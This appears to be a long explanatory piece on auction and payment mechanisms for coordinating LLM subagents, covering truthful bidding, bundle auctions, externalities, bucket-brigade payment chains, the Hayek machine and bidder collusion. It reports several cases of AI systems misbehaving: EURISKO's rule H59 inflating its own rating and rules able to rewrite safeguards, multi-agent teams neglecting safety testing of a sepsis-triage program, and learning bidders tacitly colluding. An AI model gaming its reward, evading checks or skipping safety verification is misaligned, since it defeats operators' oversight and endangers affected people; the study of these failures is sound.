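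A rerun of the market solved only 23 tasks. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the drop mainly to Gemini, whose aggressive bids kept winning tasks that suited other models better, much as the break-even formula predicts. They had tried to discourage such bids by making the penalty for failure grow with the bidder's stated confidence. But claiming a higher p also lowers the weight on failure in the bidder's score, so exaggerating still helped a bidder win. The market solved 28 tasks when the bidders' prompts included past results and an instruction to start from them. This is weak evidence that the fix worked, because the unmodified market had solved 29 tasks in one run and 23 in another.

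### Paying by outcome

An operator can also penalize overconfident bids. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) proposes an auction in which each seller reports its chance of success and its cost. A bid's score is the value of the task times the reported chance of success, minus the reported cost, and the highest positive score wins. If an evaluator accepts the work, the winner receives the full value of the task minus the runner-up's score. If the evaluator rejects it, the winner pays the runner-up's score.

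Suppose a task is worth 10. Seller A has an 80% chance of success and a cost of 1, so its score is 7. Seller B has a 90% chance and a cost of 3, so its score is 6. A wins, receives 4 if the work passes and pays 6 if it fails. Its average payment is 2 and its average profit is 1, which is the difference between the two scores. If A's true chance were only 60%, it could still win by claiming 80%, but it would lose 1 per task on average. A's report affects whether it wins but not what it receives, so it does best to report what it believes.

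The rule gives sellers a reason to report their chances of success honestly, but their estimates can still be wrong. A seller that honestly overestimates its chance at 80% will still take the task from B. Its losses should eventually drain its account, but only after a number of failures. Sellers also need a reserve of credits to cover negative payments, which shuts out a new subagent with an empty account, however good it is.

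Chen and colleagues call their auction error-aware because it allows for mistakes by the evaluator as well as the sellers. They prove that the expected welfare loss is at most 2VL × (seller error + evaluator error), where V is the task's value, L is the steepest slope of the curve that converts ability into a chance of success, and each error is a root-mean-square size on the ability scale. For the common logistic curve, L is 1/4. If both errors are 0.5, enough to move a 50% chance of success to about 62%, the limit is half the task's value, so the guarantee is weak unless the errors are small.

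The proof that honesty pays also assumes that rivals' bids contain no information about whether the evaluator will accept a seller's own work. Copies of one model violate this assumption, because pessimistic bids from the other copies suggest that the task is hard. Chen and colleagues show that the most a seller can then gain by misreporting is the value of the task times the largest change that rivals' bids would make to its estimate of the chance of acceptance.

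In tests on recorded results from 11 older models, the auction offered a better balance of cost and quality than five central routers on all six benchmarks, though its lead on one was negligible. Each model's forecasts came from a small network trained on that model's past results. An orchestrator with the same records could run those networks itself.

### Resources that a subagent needs together

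Sometimes a subagent has accurate information about what it needs but cannot express it in the bids the market accepts. Suppose a coder needs both a processor slice and a block of memory. Together they are worth 10 to it, but either alone is worth nothing. A searcher values the processor slice alone at 6, and a checker values the memory alone at 3. The best allocation gives both resources to the coder, for a total value of 10, compared with 9 if they are split between the searcher and the checker.

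The market, however, sells the processor and memory in two separate second-price auctions. If the coder bids 5 in each, it loses the processor to the searcher and pays 3 for memory it cannot use. The total value is then 6, which is lower than if the coder had not bid. A bidder that needs several items together risks paying for some without getting the rest, which economists call the exposure problem. The coder has no safe bid for the memory, because the memory's value depends on the result of the processor auction.

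Selling the resources one after the other doesn't help. Once the coder has paid 3 for the memory, it cannot get those credits back, so the processor is now worth the full 10 to it. If the searcher values the processor at 8, the coder outbids it and pays 11 in total for resources worth 10. Dropping out would have been worse, since the coder would have lost 3 and received nothing useful. A cautious subagent avoids such losses by bidding low, but then often misses bundles it should have won.

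A combinatorial auction removes this risk by letting a subagent bid one price for a whole bundle and pay only if it receives all of it. Mirage and Google's early auctions accepted such bids. In the example, the coder bids 10 for both resources and wins.

Choosing the winners is hard because the auction has to find the most valuable set of bids that don't claim the same resource, and the number of possible sets doubles with every additional bid. With 40 bids, there are about a trillion sets. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Good software often solves practical cases quickly, but a market that clears every second cannot rely on that.

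Bundles make the problem hard. When each task needs only one agent, an auction can quickly find the best overall matching. *IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows this for an auction that assigns requests to language-model agents.

An operator can save time with a shortcut, such as accepting the bids with the highest price per unit first. The coder offers 5 per unit and the searcher offers 6, so the searcher gets the processor and the checker gets the memory. The total value is then 9 instead of 10. This loss is small, but Mirage used a similar ranking, and its users learned to exploit the ranking by splitting their requests.

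Shortcuts in computing the allocation also undermine honest bidding. The second-price rule extends to bundles by charging each winner the value that the other bidders lose because of its bid. The coder would pay 9, since the searcher and the checker would otherwise have received that much value. But Liu and colleagues note that this rule no longer guarantees that honest bidding is the best strategy if the auction only approximates the best allocation.

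Bundle bids also require more forecasting. Ten resources can form 1,023 bundles, and a subagent that misjudges its token use for one task is unlikely to value hundreds of combinations well. It is simpler to sell standard packages, such as a processor slice with a fixed amount of memory and tokens. These suit subagents with typical needs but waste resources on the rest. The operator could also let subagents return incomplete bundles for a refund, but a full refund would let them tie up resources for free while they wait for the missing pieces.

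### Costs that fall on other subagents

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party making a decision. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on token use, treats congestion among agents as an externality. A long request might be worth 8 credits to the subagent that sends it but delay twenty others on the same server, at a cost of half a credit each. The subagent will bid up to 8 credits even though the request costs the others 10 in total.

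A second-price auction already charges the winner for part of its effect on others, because the winner pays the second-highest bid, which is what the slice was worth to the best losing bidder. The price does not cover the effect on subagents that share the machine but did not bid for that slice. The operator can add a congestion charge, in this case 10 credits, and the subagent will drop the request. But to set the charge, the operator has to estimate how many subagents the request will delay and how much value they will lose. If the operator asks them, they have a reason to exaggerate their losses.

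Lost cache reuse is a less visible form of waste. A language-model server can keep the intermediate results of text it has processed. If the next request starts with the same text, the server can skip that part of the work, but a different server would have to redo it. Consider two requests and two servers. The first request continues a conversation stored on server A, so its net value is 9 there and only 5 on server B. The second has a net value of 8 on A and 7 on B. If the second request takes A and the first has to use B, the second gains 1 while the first loses 4.

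Liu and colleagues built a cache-aware auction to handle this. It records the last text that each agent processed in each conversation and measures how much of a new request matches that text. It uses this measure to predict cost, speed and quality for every pairing of request and agent, and chooses the set of pairings with the highest total value. The auction charges each request for the service itself plus any loss it causes to the other requests. In the example, it would charge the second request 4 extra for server A, so server B is the better option for that request.

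On a test with multi-turn conversations, the auction reused stored text for 80% of the input, compared with 53% for the best of the five competing methods. Liu and colleagues report a 35% cost saving over one competing method on this test, but the saving over a cheaper one in their comparison was 27%. On a second test, with longer contexts, one competing method was about 3% cheaper than the auction.

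The design assumes that agents report their costs honestly, which is reasonable if the operator can meter its own machines. Its payments also cover only the requests in the current round, so a request that pushes stored text out of memory is not charged for the extra work this causes later.

### Checking that benefits everyone

Externalities can also be positive, and then the market provides too little of the work that causes them. Suppose a thorough check of a program costs 6 credits and would save three other subagents 4 credits each. The check is worth 12 credits in total, but none of the three would pay for it alone, and each has a reason to wait for another to pay. In a market where subagents sell improved versions of a task, a checker that finds no faults has even more trouble getting paid, because it has nothing better to sell than what it bought.

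Teams of AI agents sometimes neglect checking even without a market. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a manager that divided the work among eight coders. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to meet both targets. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with two other models.

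Another model read the transcripts to see whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had noticed that it was missing patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents, even though they had more agents to do them. The three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. That share may not be entirely causal, because Srinivasan and colleagues observed the behaviours rather than assigning them at random. In a second task, which involved a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant.

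The agents in the experiment had no budgets and made no bids, so they did not skip checks to save credits. They mostly stayed within their assigned subtasks. A market could make the neglect worse, because subagents would have to spend credits on every check they run, but the experiment did not test this.

The most reliable fix was to make one coder responsible for the whole system's safety, let it change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having the agents review each other's work. Even with the best fix, teams of Claude Opus 4.6 remained about 8 points behind a single agent on the recommender task.

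The operator could appoint a checker and fund it directly instead of making it earn its budget from other subagents. But a fixed budget gives the checker little reason to look carefully, while a reward for each fault encourages it to report trivial ones. The operator also has no useful market price to guide how much checking to buy, because no single subagent would pay what a check is worth to all of them.

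## Collapse of payment chains between subagents

When a task takes several steps and only the final result earns a reward, it is hard to work out what each subagent deserves. Suppose a searcher finds the faulty part of a program, a coder writes a fix, and a checker tests the fix and submits it. The operator can see whether the fix works, but not how much the searcher contributed. Machine-learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A market can handle it with a payment chain, in which each subagent buys the unfinished task from the previous one and sells an improved version to the next.

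### How a reward travels backward

John Holland introduced such a payment chain in 1980 for his classifier systems, programs made of many if-then rules that compete to act. As *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) explains, each rule has a stock of credit. The rules that fit the current situation bid part of their credit, and higher bids are more likely to win. The winners' bids go into a bucket, and the winners of the previous step share its contents equally. The rule that produces the final action receives the outside reward. Holland called this the bucket brigade, after the lines of people who pass buckets of water to a fire.

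The reward moves back one step per run. In the first run of a three-step chain, only the last rule earns anything. That rule can then bid more in the second run, which pays the middle rule, and the first rule gets its share in the third. A rule that never earns a reward directly can therefore still profit by creating the conditions for rules that do.

Holland's full system was complicated and rarely performed as he had hoped, and interest in it faded. One weakness, according to *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, was that payments did not have to balance, so money could appear from nothing. According to *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025), Jürgen Schmidhuber later fixed this by making the payments balance, and Eric Baum added strict property rights in a system he named the Hayek machine.

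In the debugging example, suppose a working fix earns $1, each step costs $0.10 in compute, and several equally good subagents compete at each step. The checker that buys the fix will collect $1 and spend $0.10, so competition pushes the price of the fix up to $0.90. The coder can then expect $0.90 for its fix and will pay up to $0.80 for the searcher's findings. The searcher will pay the operator up to $0.70 for the original task.

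| Subagent | Receives | Spends on compute | Pays for the task | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | $0.80 | $0.10 | $0.70 | $0 |
| Coder | $0.90 | $0.10 | $0.80 | $0 |
| Checker | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.90 | $0 |

The winners keep nothing because an equally good rival would outbid them if they offered any less. If the nearest rival at each step spends $0.15 instead of $0.10, the checker pays $0.85, the coder $0.70 and the searcher $0.55, and each keeps $0.05.

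Now suppose only one checker can test the fix. Without a rival, it can offer $0.01 and keep $0.89. The coder spends $0.10 on a fix that sells for $0.01, so it would lose money even if the searcher's findings were free. Once the coder runs out of credits or learns not to bid, the searcher has no buyer and the checker has nothing to test. The operator loses a job worth $0.70 after costs. The checker could have paid $0.20, enough to cover the other two subagents' compute, and still kept $0.70. But the coder has already done its work by the time the checker bids, so a checker that considers only the current purchase has no reason to offer more.

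Qi and colleagues prove that bucket-brigade payments give each subagent a sound learning signal if the next winner pays what the rest of the task is worth. A monopsony, a market with only one buyer, violates that condition.

A chain can also fail when every buyer shades its bid moderately. If each buyer bids half of what the task is worth to it, the checker pays $0.45, the coder $0.175 and the searcher less than $0.04. With one more $0.10 step at the start, the first subagent would lose money, so a four-step job worth $0.60 would never begin. Supply chains have a similar problem, called double marginalization. *Contracting with a Mechanism Designer* (2025) describes it as firms at successive stages each adding their own markup, which raises prices and reduces welfare.

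### Second-price chains and clones

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they believed was the first proof that a payment chain can lead self-interested bidders to the best overall policy, meaning the best choice of who acts in each situation. In their design, an auction at each step sells the current state of the task, and the winner's profit is

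immediate reward + next winning bid − price paid.

Each agent bids to maximize its profit on the current purchase and ignores any effect on later auctions. Under a second-price rule, its best bid is the full value of the state to it. If later agents bid the same way, this value equals the total expected reward if this agent acts now and the best agents act afterwards, so the agent that should act bids the most. Chang and colleagues prove that these bids form a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own bid.

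But the payments don't balance, because the seller receives the highest bid while the buyer pays only the second-highest. A buyer can therefore bid far above the runner-up without paying more, which inflates the earnings of every agent earlier in the chain. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. The auction also has equilibria in which the agent that values a state less wins it. For example, if one agent values a state at 1 and bids 100, and another values it at 2 and bids 0, the first wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 100 to beat it.

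Their solution was to give every agent an exact clone. The two highest bids are then equal, so the buyer pays what the seller receives, but the winner makes no profit, like the winners in the table above.

They compared three payment rules, which behave very differently when a step has only one buyer.

| Payment rule | Buyer pays | Seller receives | With one buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | its own bid | the same amount | both amounts fall toward zero |
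| Second-price | second-highest bid | highest bid | buyer pays zero, operator pays the seller |
| Credit-conserving second-price | second-highest bid | second-highest bid | both amounts are zero |

In one experiment, the agents had to move five steps to the right along a line to earn a reward of 0.8. One agent could move left and the other right. Without clones, bids fell close to zero under both the first-price and the credit-conserving rules. The ordinary second-price rule kept bids near the correct values, but a bubble formed and the left-moving agent outbid the right-moving one, even when each had a clone. With clones and the credit-conserving rule, agents bid closest to the correct values and learned fastest.

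### Bankruptcies in a translation market

In October 2026, Gemp and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, studied markets between the extremes of exact clones and a single buyer. They first simulated a translation market, in which vectors of numbers stand for the tasks and languages. Each agent translates between one pair of languages at a fixed cost, and a task pays $1 when it reaches its target language. Translating directly from French to English costs $0.50, but going through Spanish costs $0.02. The best route from French to Korean goes through Spanish and English and costs $0.04. The agents had to find such routes by buying and selling half-finished tasks.

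With one agent per language pair, many steps had only one real buyer. Only one agent could translate a task from Spanish. Two could translate from German, but for any given task only one of them led toward the target language, so the other bid zero. An operator that only counted the agents at each step would have missed the monopsony in the German case.

Under the first-price rule, sole buyers learned to bid almost nothing. Under the credit-conserving rule, they paid nothing, so the sellers received nothing. Sellers did receive money under the ordinary second-price rule, but it came from the platform, which had to contribute $0.88 at the Spanish step alone for tasks with a $1 reward.

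Bankruptcies spread backward from sellers that went unpaid. The French-to-Spanish and English-to-German translators could not cover their costs and failed. The English-to-German translator had been one of the buyers at the English step, so its exit left some tasks there with a single buyer, which could then cut its bid to zero and bankrupt the agents before it. Because every translation cost something, this continued until all routes had failed.

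Gemp and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding competition. They put several agents on each language pair and varied their costs by up to 50% in either direction. With two agents per pair, the market could find the $0.04 route without subsidies, and the agents made a profit. In first-price auctions, however, this worked with only two of the four bid-learning methods they tried, while all four worked with four agents per pair. The results average only three runs of a toy problem, but the backward spread of bankruptcies follows directly from the payment rules.

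The two methods that failed with two agents per pair both model the highest rival bid. Thompson sampling draws a random guess from a range around its estimate, so about half its bids are too low even when the estimate is right. In a thin market, it loses half the auctions it should win, often to a worse agent, and the chain breaks. The "Bayes-optimal" method always makes the bid it expects to be most profitable, which can be below its estimate of the rival bid. When such a bid loses, the result confirms the estimate, so the method becomes more certain and stops learning before it finds the right bid.

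### Learning to bid too little

Gemp and colleagues then ran markets with real language models. For the News Market, they generated 1,000 fictional corporate and scientific controversies and split the documents among four publishers' archives. Two agents competed to search each archive, one with narrow queries and one with broad ones, and a sales agent wrote the final answer. A second test used HotpotQA, in which each question requires facts from two of ten paragraphs.

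All the market's agents used the same small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and only the small networks that set their bids learned. The baseline was a single agent that searched and answered by itself, using either Flash-Lite or the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Method | News Market success | Cost per task | HotpotQA success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market, Mirror Descent bidding | 73.4% | 0.10¢ | 85.0% | 0.34¢ |
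| Market, PPO bidding | 40.0% | 0.05¢ | 58.0% | 0.29¢ |
| Single agent, small model | 48.4% | 0.03¢ | 84.8% | 0.04¢ |
| Single agent, large model | 78.8% | 1.06¢ | 91.2% | 1.68¢ |

On the News Market, the choice of bidding algorithm changed the success rate by 33 percentage points with the same language model and auction rules. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, scores each bid by comparing its profit with the agent's recent average. Suppose an agent has been making $0.20 per auction and its rivals start to bid more. If it bids higher and loses, it makes nothing, and if it wins, it might make only $0.05. Both results are below its average, so PPO lowers the bid when it should raise it. Tasks in the PPO market ended after 1.85 steps on average, compared with 3.12 under Mirror Descent, which suggests that the sales agent often had to answer with too little evidence.

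Mirror Descent uses a simpler rule. It shades its bids less after a loss and more after a win, and it separately learns what the task is worth, so a thin profit margin doesn't keep it from bidding enough to win.

The comparison with the single agent is less clear because the market had help that the single agent lacked. Another language model, the assessor, rated how useful each agent would be at every step, and the bidding networks used those ratings. The assessor's instructions for the News Market specified that the sales agent could not contribute until the others had gathered the facts. On HotpotQA, the market was no more accurate than a single agent with the same model and cost about eight times as much, mostly because of the assessor.

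The third test, Omni-MATH, used competition mathematics problems. Agents bid to write, check or refine a solution, and a "submitter" bid to hand it in and end the task. Work continued only when some agent valued it above submitting. The market solved 74.8% of the problems with an average of 0.28 refinements. A prompted controller solved 72.6% with 0.24 refinements, and refining every solution twice solved 71.8%. The bidders in this test used PPO, so PPO does not always fail. Most problems needed no refinement, which may have given PPO fewer chances to break the chain.

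### The price of anarchy

Economists measure the welfare lost to shading with the price of anarchy, which is the welfare at the worst equilibrium divided by the best possible welfare. A value of 1 means no loss. For a single first-price auction, the value is guaranteed to be at least 1 − 1/e, the 63% floor mentioned earlier, but Trivedi and colleagues show that close competition raises this floor.

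Suppose the best bidder for a task values it at $1 on average, and a second bidder always values it at $0.50 or more. Two bidders are then always willing to pay $0.50, so the winning bid cannot settle below that. Welfare is therefore at least $0.50, and the general guarantee still secures 63% of the remaining $0.50. Together this gives about $0.82. If the second bidder's value is always at least a fraction α of the expected best, the guaranteed share is

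(1 − 1/e) + α/e.

A rival that is only usually competitive helps much less, because bidders shade their bids more when they know it is sometimes missing. If models value a task at 90% or more of the average best value on only 90% of tasks, the guarantee stays at 63% with two such models and rises to 74% with four and 84% with sixteen. By the same formula, two models improve the guarantee only if they fall short on fewer than about 7% of tasks.

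Trivedi and colleagues tested this on EmbedLLM, a collection of language models' scored answers to more than 30,000 prompts. With 110 models bidding, the first-price auction achieved 99.2% of the best possible welfare, and 98.8% at an equilibrium chosen to be bad. Choosing the best model for each of 20 groups of similar prompts achieved 89.4%.

In smaller markets, the welfare loss depended more on which models took part. Among four similar models, the auction lost 0.4% of welfare at the bad equilibrium. With one strong model and three weak specialists, the strong model's nearest rival was often far behind, and the loss was 5.1%. Replacing one specialist with a second strong model cut the loss to 0.8%.

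The search for equilibria started from honest bids, so it may have missed worse outcomes. The simulations also leave out bidders that are still learning, and the PPO results show that such bidders can do much worse.

The guarantee also covers only one auction at a time. A sole bidder does not reduce welfare in a single auction, because it still does the work even though it pays almost nothing. In a payment chain, however, that low price is the previous subagent's income, so the chain can collapse even when each auction has a perfect score.

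### Competitors, subsidies and reserve bidders

Adding competitors is the best-tested remedy. An extra bidder uses little extra compute in Gemp and colleagues' design, because only the winner runs its language model. But a new bidder helps only if it can do the same step on the same task as the existing ones, so the operator should look for steps where the second-highest bid is often zero. Stronger competition also worsens the winner's curse when bids are based on poor forecasts.

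An internal operator can provide subsidies more easily than a commercial platform because it can create credits. The $0.88 subsidy in the translation market need not cost it real money. But the market bubbles that Chang and colleagues found would remain. A buyer that doesn't pay its own bid can pass an inflated price to the seller, and the wrong subagent may then win earlier auctions.

Supply chains sometimes avoid double marginalization with a two-part tariff, which combines a fixed fee with a price per unit. An operator could do something similar by refunding each subagent's $0.10 of compute on top of the market price it receives. The coder would then cover its costs even if the only checker offered $0.01. However, the coder could learn almost nothing from such a low price about which fixes are valuable, and the operator would also be paying for useless work.

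A reserve bidder may be more useful. This is the operator's own model, and it always bids what the task is worth to it. Suppose the reserve bidder in the debugging example is an inefficient checker that spends $0.40 per fix. It bids $0.60, so the specialist checker has to pay at least that much, and the coder can cover its costs again. The specialist still wins and keeps up to $0.30. A monopsony at the coding step would need a separate reserve bidder.

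Trivedi and colleagues prove that a reserve bidder whose value averages half the best value gives the same 82% guarantee as a rival that always reaches half, even if the reserve bidder falls short on some tasks. They simulated reserve bidders in single auctions with the strongest model and five random rivals. Weak or average reserve bidders changed little, because these markets were already efficient. At the bad equilibrium, reserve bidders from the better half of the models raised welfare in the worst 0.1% of markets from about 94% to 96%. Excluding weak models before the auction helped by a similarly small amount, but a strict filter reduced welfare by removing models that were best for particular prompts.

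In a chain, the reserve bidder also has to estimate what half-finished work is worth. An operator that can estimate this well at every step already has much of the information an orchestrator would need.

### Whether owned subagents need a profit

An operator's own subagents cannot leave the market, so they don't need a profit to stay. The sole checker bids $0.01 only because the operator trained it to maximize its own profit. The operator could instead require every subagent to bid the full value it expects and pay that bid. The checker would then pay $0.90 and the coder $0.80, as if each step had competing buyers.

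In Gemp and colleagues' bidding networks, one part predicts what a state is worth and is corrected against actual earnings, and another sets how far below that value to bid. An operator could remove the second part so that agents bid the full predicted value. Gemp and colleagues required full-value bids only under the two second-price rules, so their first-price results do not show how well this would work.

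Bidding full value creates a problem if the operator enforces budgets. Suppose the checker succeeds on 90% of fixes, so each fix is worth $0.80 to it. If it pays $0.80, it gains $0.10 on each success and loses $0.90 on each failure. It breaks even on average, but a run of failures will eventually empty its account, whatever its starting balance. The operator therefore has to refill accounts or leave subagents a small margin, and it cannot treat every bankruptcy as a sign of poor work.

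*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (Xu, Qi et al., 2026) removes profit from bidding entirely. Agents bid a number between 0 and 1, and the highest bidder acts. The winner's bid sets the share of the later reward that goes back to the previous agent, and the winner keeps the rest. If the final reward is 1 and all three winners bid 0.8, the last agent keeps 0.20, the middle one 0.16 and the first about 0.13. The system discards what the first agent passes back. These amounts are training credit, which determines how strongly each agent reinforces its own actions.

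The agents learn how to bid from the whole team's results. After a run, the system returns to a turn on which at least two agents bid, lowers the winner's bid so that the runner-up acts instead, and plays the task to the end. It then compares the total rewards of the two runs, and training favours whichever bid led to the better result. An agent gains nothing by underpaying the one before it, so a sole buyer has no incentive to cut its bid to zero. But the system makes this comparison only when at least two agents bid, so it would not correct a sole buyer whose bid happened to be too low.

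Xu and colleagues tested the method in the video game Minecraft, where three agents specialized in gathering wood, mining and crafting had to make an iron pickaxe. The average reward was about 42. It fell to 31 when random numbers replaced the bids used to divide credit, and to 15 when the agents simply took turns. The comparison held training compute equal, including the compute used for replays. The replays require the system to restore an earlier state, which is easy in a game but often impossible once a subagent has sent an email or changed a live database.

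## Subagents that earn without contributing

A payment chain can keep running while paying subagents that contribute nothing. Suppose a searcher and a summarizer each earn 5 credits per task. Removing the searcher would lower the system's success rate from 80% to 60%, while removing the summarizer would leave it at 80%. Because they earn the same, both can afford the same amount of compute, even though the searcher's work is worth more to the operator.

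### Parasitic rules in EURISKO

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a discovery program from the early 1980s, had this problem even though it had no market. It consisted of heuristics, or rules of thumb, that proposed new concepts and new heuristics. Each rule had a rating of up to 1,000, called Worth. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat describes a rule named H59, one of the first that the program wrote for itself, which quickly reached a Worth of 999. At first he could not understand why, but H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a new conjecture received a high rating.

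Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to stop because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally put a small part of the code out of their reach. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) mentions other rules that wasted time more directly, doing little except triggering themselves again and again.

Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, called EURISKO rules that earned without contributing "parasites" and traced them to the way the system allocated processing time. Higher ratings entitled a rule to more processing time, and rules could raise ratings without giving up any resources. Protecting code from modification solves this only if it covers every rule that assigns ratings, which leaves a large part of the system unable to adapt. Banning rules from rewarding themselves isn't enough either. If one rule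 consistently rates another highly, the favoured rule benefits from passing some of its resources back. This "kickback" works even if it doesn't change any ratings, because it gives more influence to the rule that already rates it highly.

One remedy for rules that earn credits without contributing is a currency that rules can transfer but not create. Suppose two useless rules pay each other 10 credits a round for praise. Each gains 10 credits a round if praise creates credits, but neither gains anything if the credits come out of the payer's account, because the two payments cancel. If each rule also pays 1 credit a round for processor time, a pair that starts with 100 credits between them runs out after 50 rounds. Nobody has to work out what the rules are doing, and the same reasoning applies to a ring of any size.

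A ring can still survive if a subagent outside it keeps paying. Miller and Drexler accepted that a productive program might unknowingly support a useless one, but expected competition to weed this out. They illustrated this with a simulation of repeated trades between programs that always cooperated, programs that always cheated, and programs that copied their partner's previous move. The cheaters multiplied while there were plenty of unconditional cooperators to exploit, then died out as the copying programs took over. Cheaters are weeded out this way only if buyers can recognize a bad purchase and meet the seller again. A coder that buys search results may not be able to tell whether a useless fix came from bad results or its own mistake.

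### Property rights in the Hayek machine

Conserving money does not ensure that it goes to the subagents that contributed. In Holland's bucket brigade, all the rules that won at one step share the next step's payment. Suppose a useful rule and two idle ones share $0.90 equally. An idle rule that bid $0.10 receives $0.30, a profit of $0.20 for contributing nothing. Schmidhuber's early designs conserved money but did not fully protect ownership. According to *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, an agent could steal another's money and use it for a while without helping the system.

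Baum built the Hayek machine to keep agents from earning without contributing. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) describes the aim as giving each agent a motive to improve the performance of the whole system. In the machine's payment chain, only one agent at a time owns the right to act on the task. An agent that buys the task for 50 credits loses 20 if the next bidder pays 30 for it, and makes 10 if the next bidder pays 60. No other agent shares in the gain or loss.

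Baum tested the machine on Blocks World, a puzzle in which agents copy the colour sequence of a goal stack by moving blocks one at a time between three other stacks. Later versions started from random computer code. Baum and Durdanovic (2001) report in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* that their economy learned to solve almost all random problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods solved problems with stacks of at most 8. It also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube. These results are among the strongest experimental evidence that payments alone can organize agents that nobody designed to work together.

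The result was hard to reproduce. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber rebuilt a later version, Hayek4, and first hand-installed five agents that Baum and Durdanovic had reported as a complete solution. These reached stacks of 20 blocks within 800 tasks and 30 within 1,000. When the economy had to find its own agents, it typically reached stacks of 5 and then stopped improving. The payment rules could therefore sustain a good team that the economy could not find by itself. Kwee and colleagues concluded that keeping a Hayek machine stable was still "an art". They had changed a few details, such as giving every task the same reward regardless of its size, so their difficulties may not all come from the original design.

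### Rich incumbents and better newcomers

Wealth can protect a subagent after it has stopped being the best choice. The problem is worst when bids depend directly on wealth, as they did in Holland's system. If every rule bids a tenth of its credit, a rule with 200 credits bids 20 and outbids a new rule with 50 credits, which bids 5, even if the new rule would do the job better.

The Hayek machine separated an agent's bid from its wealth, so a rich agent could bid low. But a poor agent still can't spend credits it doesn't have. Suppose a slice of processor time is worth 8 credits to an incumbent with 500 credits and 10 to a newcomer with 5. In a first-price auction, the incumbent can bid just over 5, win every slice and make a profit of almost 3 credits on each. The operator loses 2 credits of value per slice, and the newcomer never gets a chance to earn the credits it needs to compete.

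Wealth may also determine which subagents multiply. Hayek4 let agents with more than 1,000 credits create children, and the parents took a share of their children's profits. In the language-model market of Qi and colleagues, effective agents that accumulate wealth become the templates for new variants. An agent's early luck can therefore influence the population long after that agent is gone.

Wealth doesn't reliably measure contribution either. Kwee and colleagues also tested Hayek4 on a small maze in which two positions looked identical but required opposite moves, so the agents had to store one bit of memory. The economy grew to 1,000 agents or more, then shrank to eight that solved the maze after about 1,000 attempts. All eight bid 100 credits, the full reward, and so broke even on each step, but their balances varied widely. The agent that took the last step to the goal was indispensable,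 but an operator ranking the agents by wealth would have put it at the bottom, with about 104 credits. The agent that acted just before it on one of the routes had 951. The difference presumably arose before competition pushed up the bids.

Rent can drain unused balances, but a fixed rent bankrupts newcomers sooner than wealthy incumbents. At 1 credit per round, the newcomer above would last 5 rounds and the incumbent 500. A charge on large balances, like Mirage's tax on savings, is easier on newcomers. Hayek4 instead taxed agents in proportion to the computing time they used.

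Bankruptcy removes subagents that keep paying more than their work earns, but a rich one can take a long time to fail. An incumbent with 500 credits that has become useless and loses 2 credits on every purchase can make 250 purchases before it runs out. Raising the charge bankrupts such subagents sooner, but it also removes good ones after a short run of bad luck.

The operator can also guarantee each new agent a trial. In Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, new agents could enter the market only if they had a higher expected value than their direct competitors. The system has to let them act to find out whether they do. In Kwee and colleagues' version, new agents always won their auctions. When the five hand-installed agents worked alongside these new agents, progress was much slower, probably because the new agents kept interrupting a team that already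 worked.

Even rare trials of new agents cause trouble in a long chain of moves. One Hayek4 solution for a stack of four blocks took 11 moves. If each move had a 5% chance of going to a new agent, 43% of runs would include at least one. The operator can reduce the damage by trying new agents on copies of the task and giving the user the incumbent's result, though this requires running both agents.

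### Low bids without an agreement

Bidders can also keep more than they would in a competitive market by holding prices down together. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) defines algorithmic collusion as collusion that arises when learning agents interact repeatedly, without anyone having programmed them to collude. The agents don't need to exchange messages.

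In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two bidders competing for an item worth 1 to each. The bidders used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of how profitable each possible bid is. They usually chose the bid with the highest estimate and sometimes tried another at random. Bids went up in steps of 0.05. In a single auction, the only equilibrium is for both to bid the highest amount below 1. Each of the 1,000 experiments ran for a million auctions.

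Under the second-price rule, the bidders reached this competitive level. Under the first-price rule, the average bid was only 0.24.

Suppose two bidders each offer 0.20 for an item worth 1 to them, and the auction breaks the tie at random. Each makes 0.80 half the time, or 0.40 on average. In a second-price auction, a bidder that raises its bid by any amount wins every time, still pays 0.20 and makes 0.80. In a first-price auction, it makes more than 0.40 only if its new bid is below 0.60. Random experiments with bids above 0.60, such as 0.80, therefore look like mistakes.

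Further simulations suggested a different main cause. In a first-price auction, the winner profits most by beating its rival by as little as possible, so a bidder that abandons a low bid learns to go up by only one step. The rival starts to lose and tries other bids, and the two often end up at a low price again. In a second-price auction, the winner's profit does not depend on its own bid, so it has no reason to lower that bid.

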